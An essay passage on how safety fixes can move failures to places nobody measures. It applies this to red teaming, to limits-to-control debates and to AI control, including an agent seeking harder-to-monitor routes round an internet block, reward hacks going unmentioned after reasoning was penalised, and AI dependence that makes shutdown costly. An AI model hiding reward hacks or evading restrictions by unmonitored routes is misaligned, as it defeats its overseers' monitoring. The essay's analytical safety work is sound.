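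An improvement may also come from a change in the problem. For example, professional credentials lowered the minimum sum of a model's two error rates. A developer who saw only the improvement might wrongly promise the same results for anonymous users, for whom the old minimum still applies.

A frontier can move because failures have shifted to conditions that nobody is measuring. Carlson and Doyle's designed forests have far higher yields than random ones, and anyone who tested them only with the expected sparks would see that improvement but miss the losses that occur when sparks land elsewhere. *Out of Control* (2025), which argues for using formal control theory in AI alignment, makes a similar point about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Passing such tests is evidence of safety under the conditions the testers tried, but it doesn't prove safety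 under a wider range of conditions.

Critics of the limits-to-control argument sometimes come close to this error. One said that we could describe toy worlds in which an AI keeps its own evolution under control. Such a world would refute a claim about every conceivable world, but it wouldn't show whether control is possible in ours. Another expected control to be easier for a superintelligence, because intelligence creates safeguards. The commenter on *Designing for Perpetual Control* was more careful, noting that greater intelligence brings both greater risks and better means of handling them, and that the tradeoffs between the two are very uncertain.

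A claim that no limit exists needs as general a proof as a claim that one does. Guo's survey includes such proofs, such as one showing that a single control law works for every plant below the critical slope. An agent's success on a hundred tasks is not comparable proof that it will succeed on the rest of the tasks in the class.

### Using the metaphor to find displaced failures

The waterbed metaphor is most useful as a prompt for developers to ask where a failure might have gone after a fix, and to compare failure rates there before and after. The failure may have moved to other wordings, other users, later steps of the task or a channel that nobody monitors, as when the penalty on written reasoning left more reward hacks unmentioned. This search doesn't assume any law, and if it finds nothing, the fix may have worked.

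The essay on restrictions is helpful when read this way. A developer who blocks an agent's usual route to the internet should check which other routes the agent tries and whether any are harder to monitor. If the agent reports the obstacle and stops, the restriction hasn't moved the problem elsewhere.

The same question applies to controlling AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI can become difficult to control long before it becomes impossible to shut down, because stopping it may interrupt essential services. If a hospital relies on an AI to schedule its staff, switching it off could end one danger but leave wards without nurses. A backup schedule that staff have practised using provides slack, so the hospital can stop the AI without moving the harm to patients.
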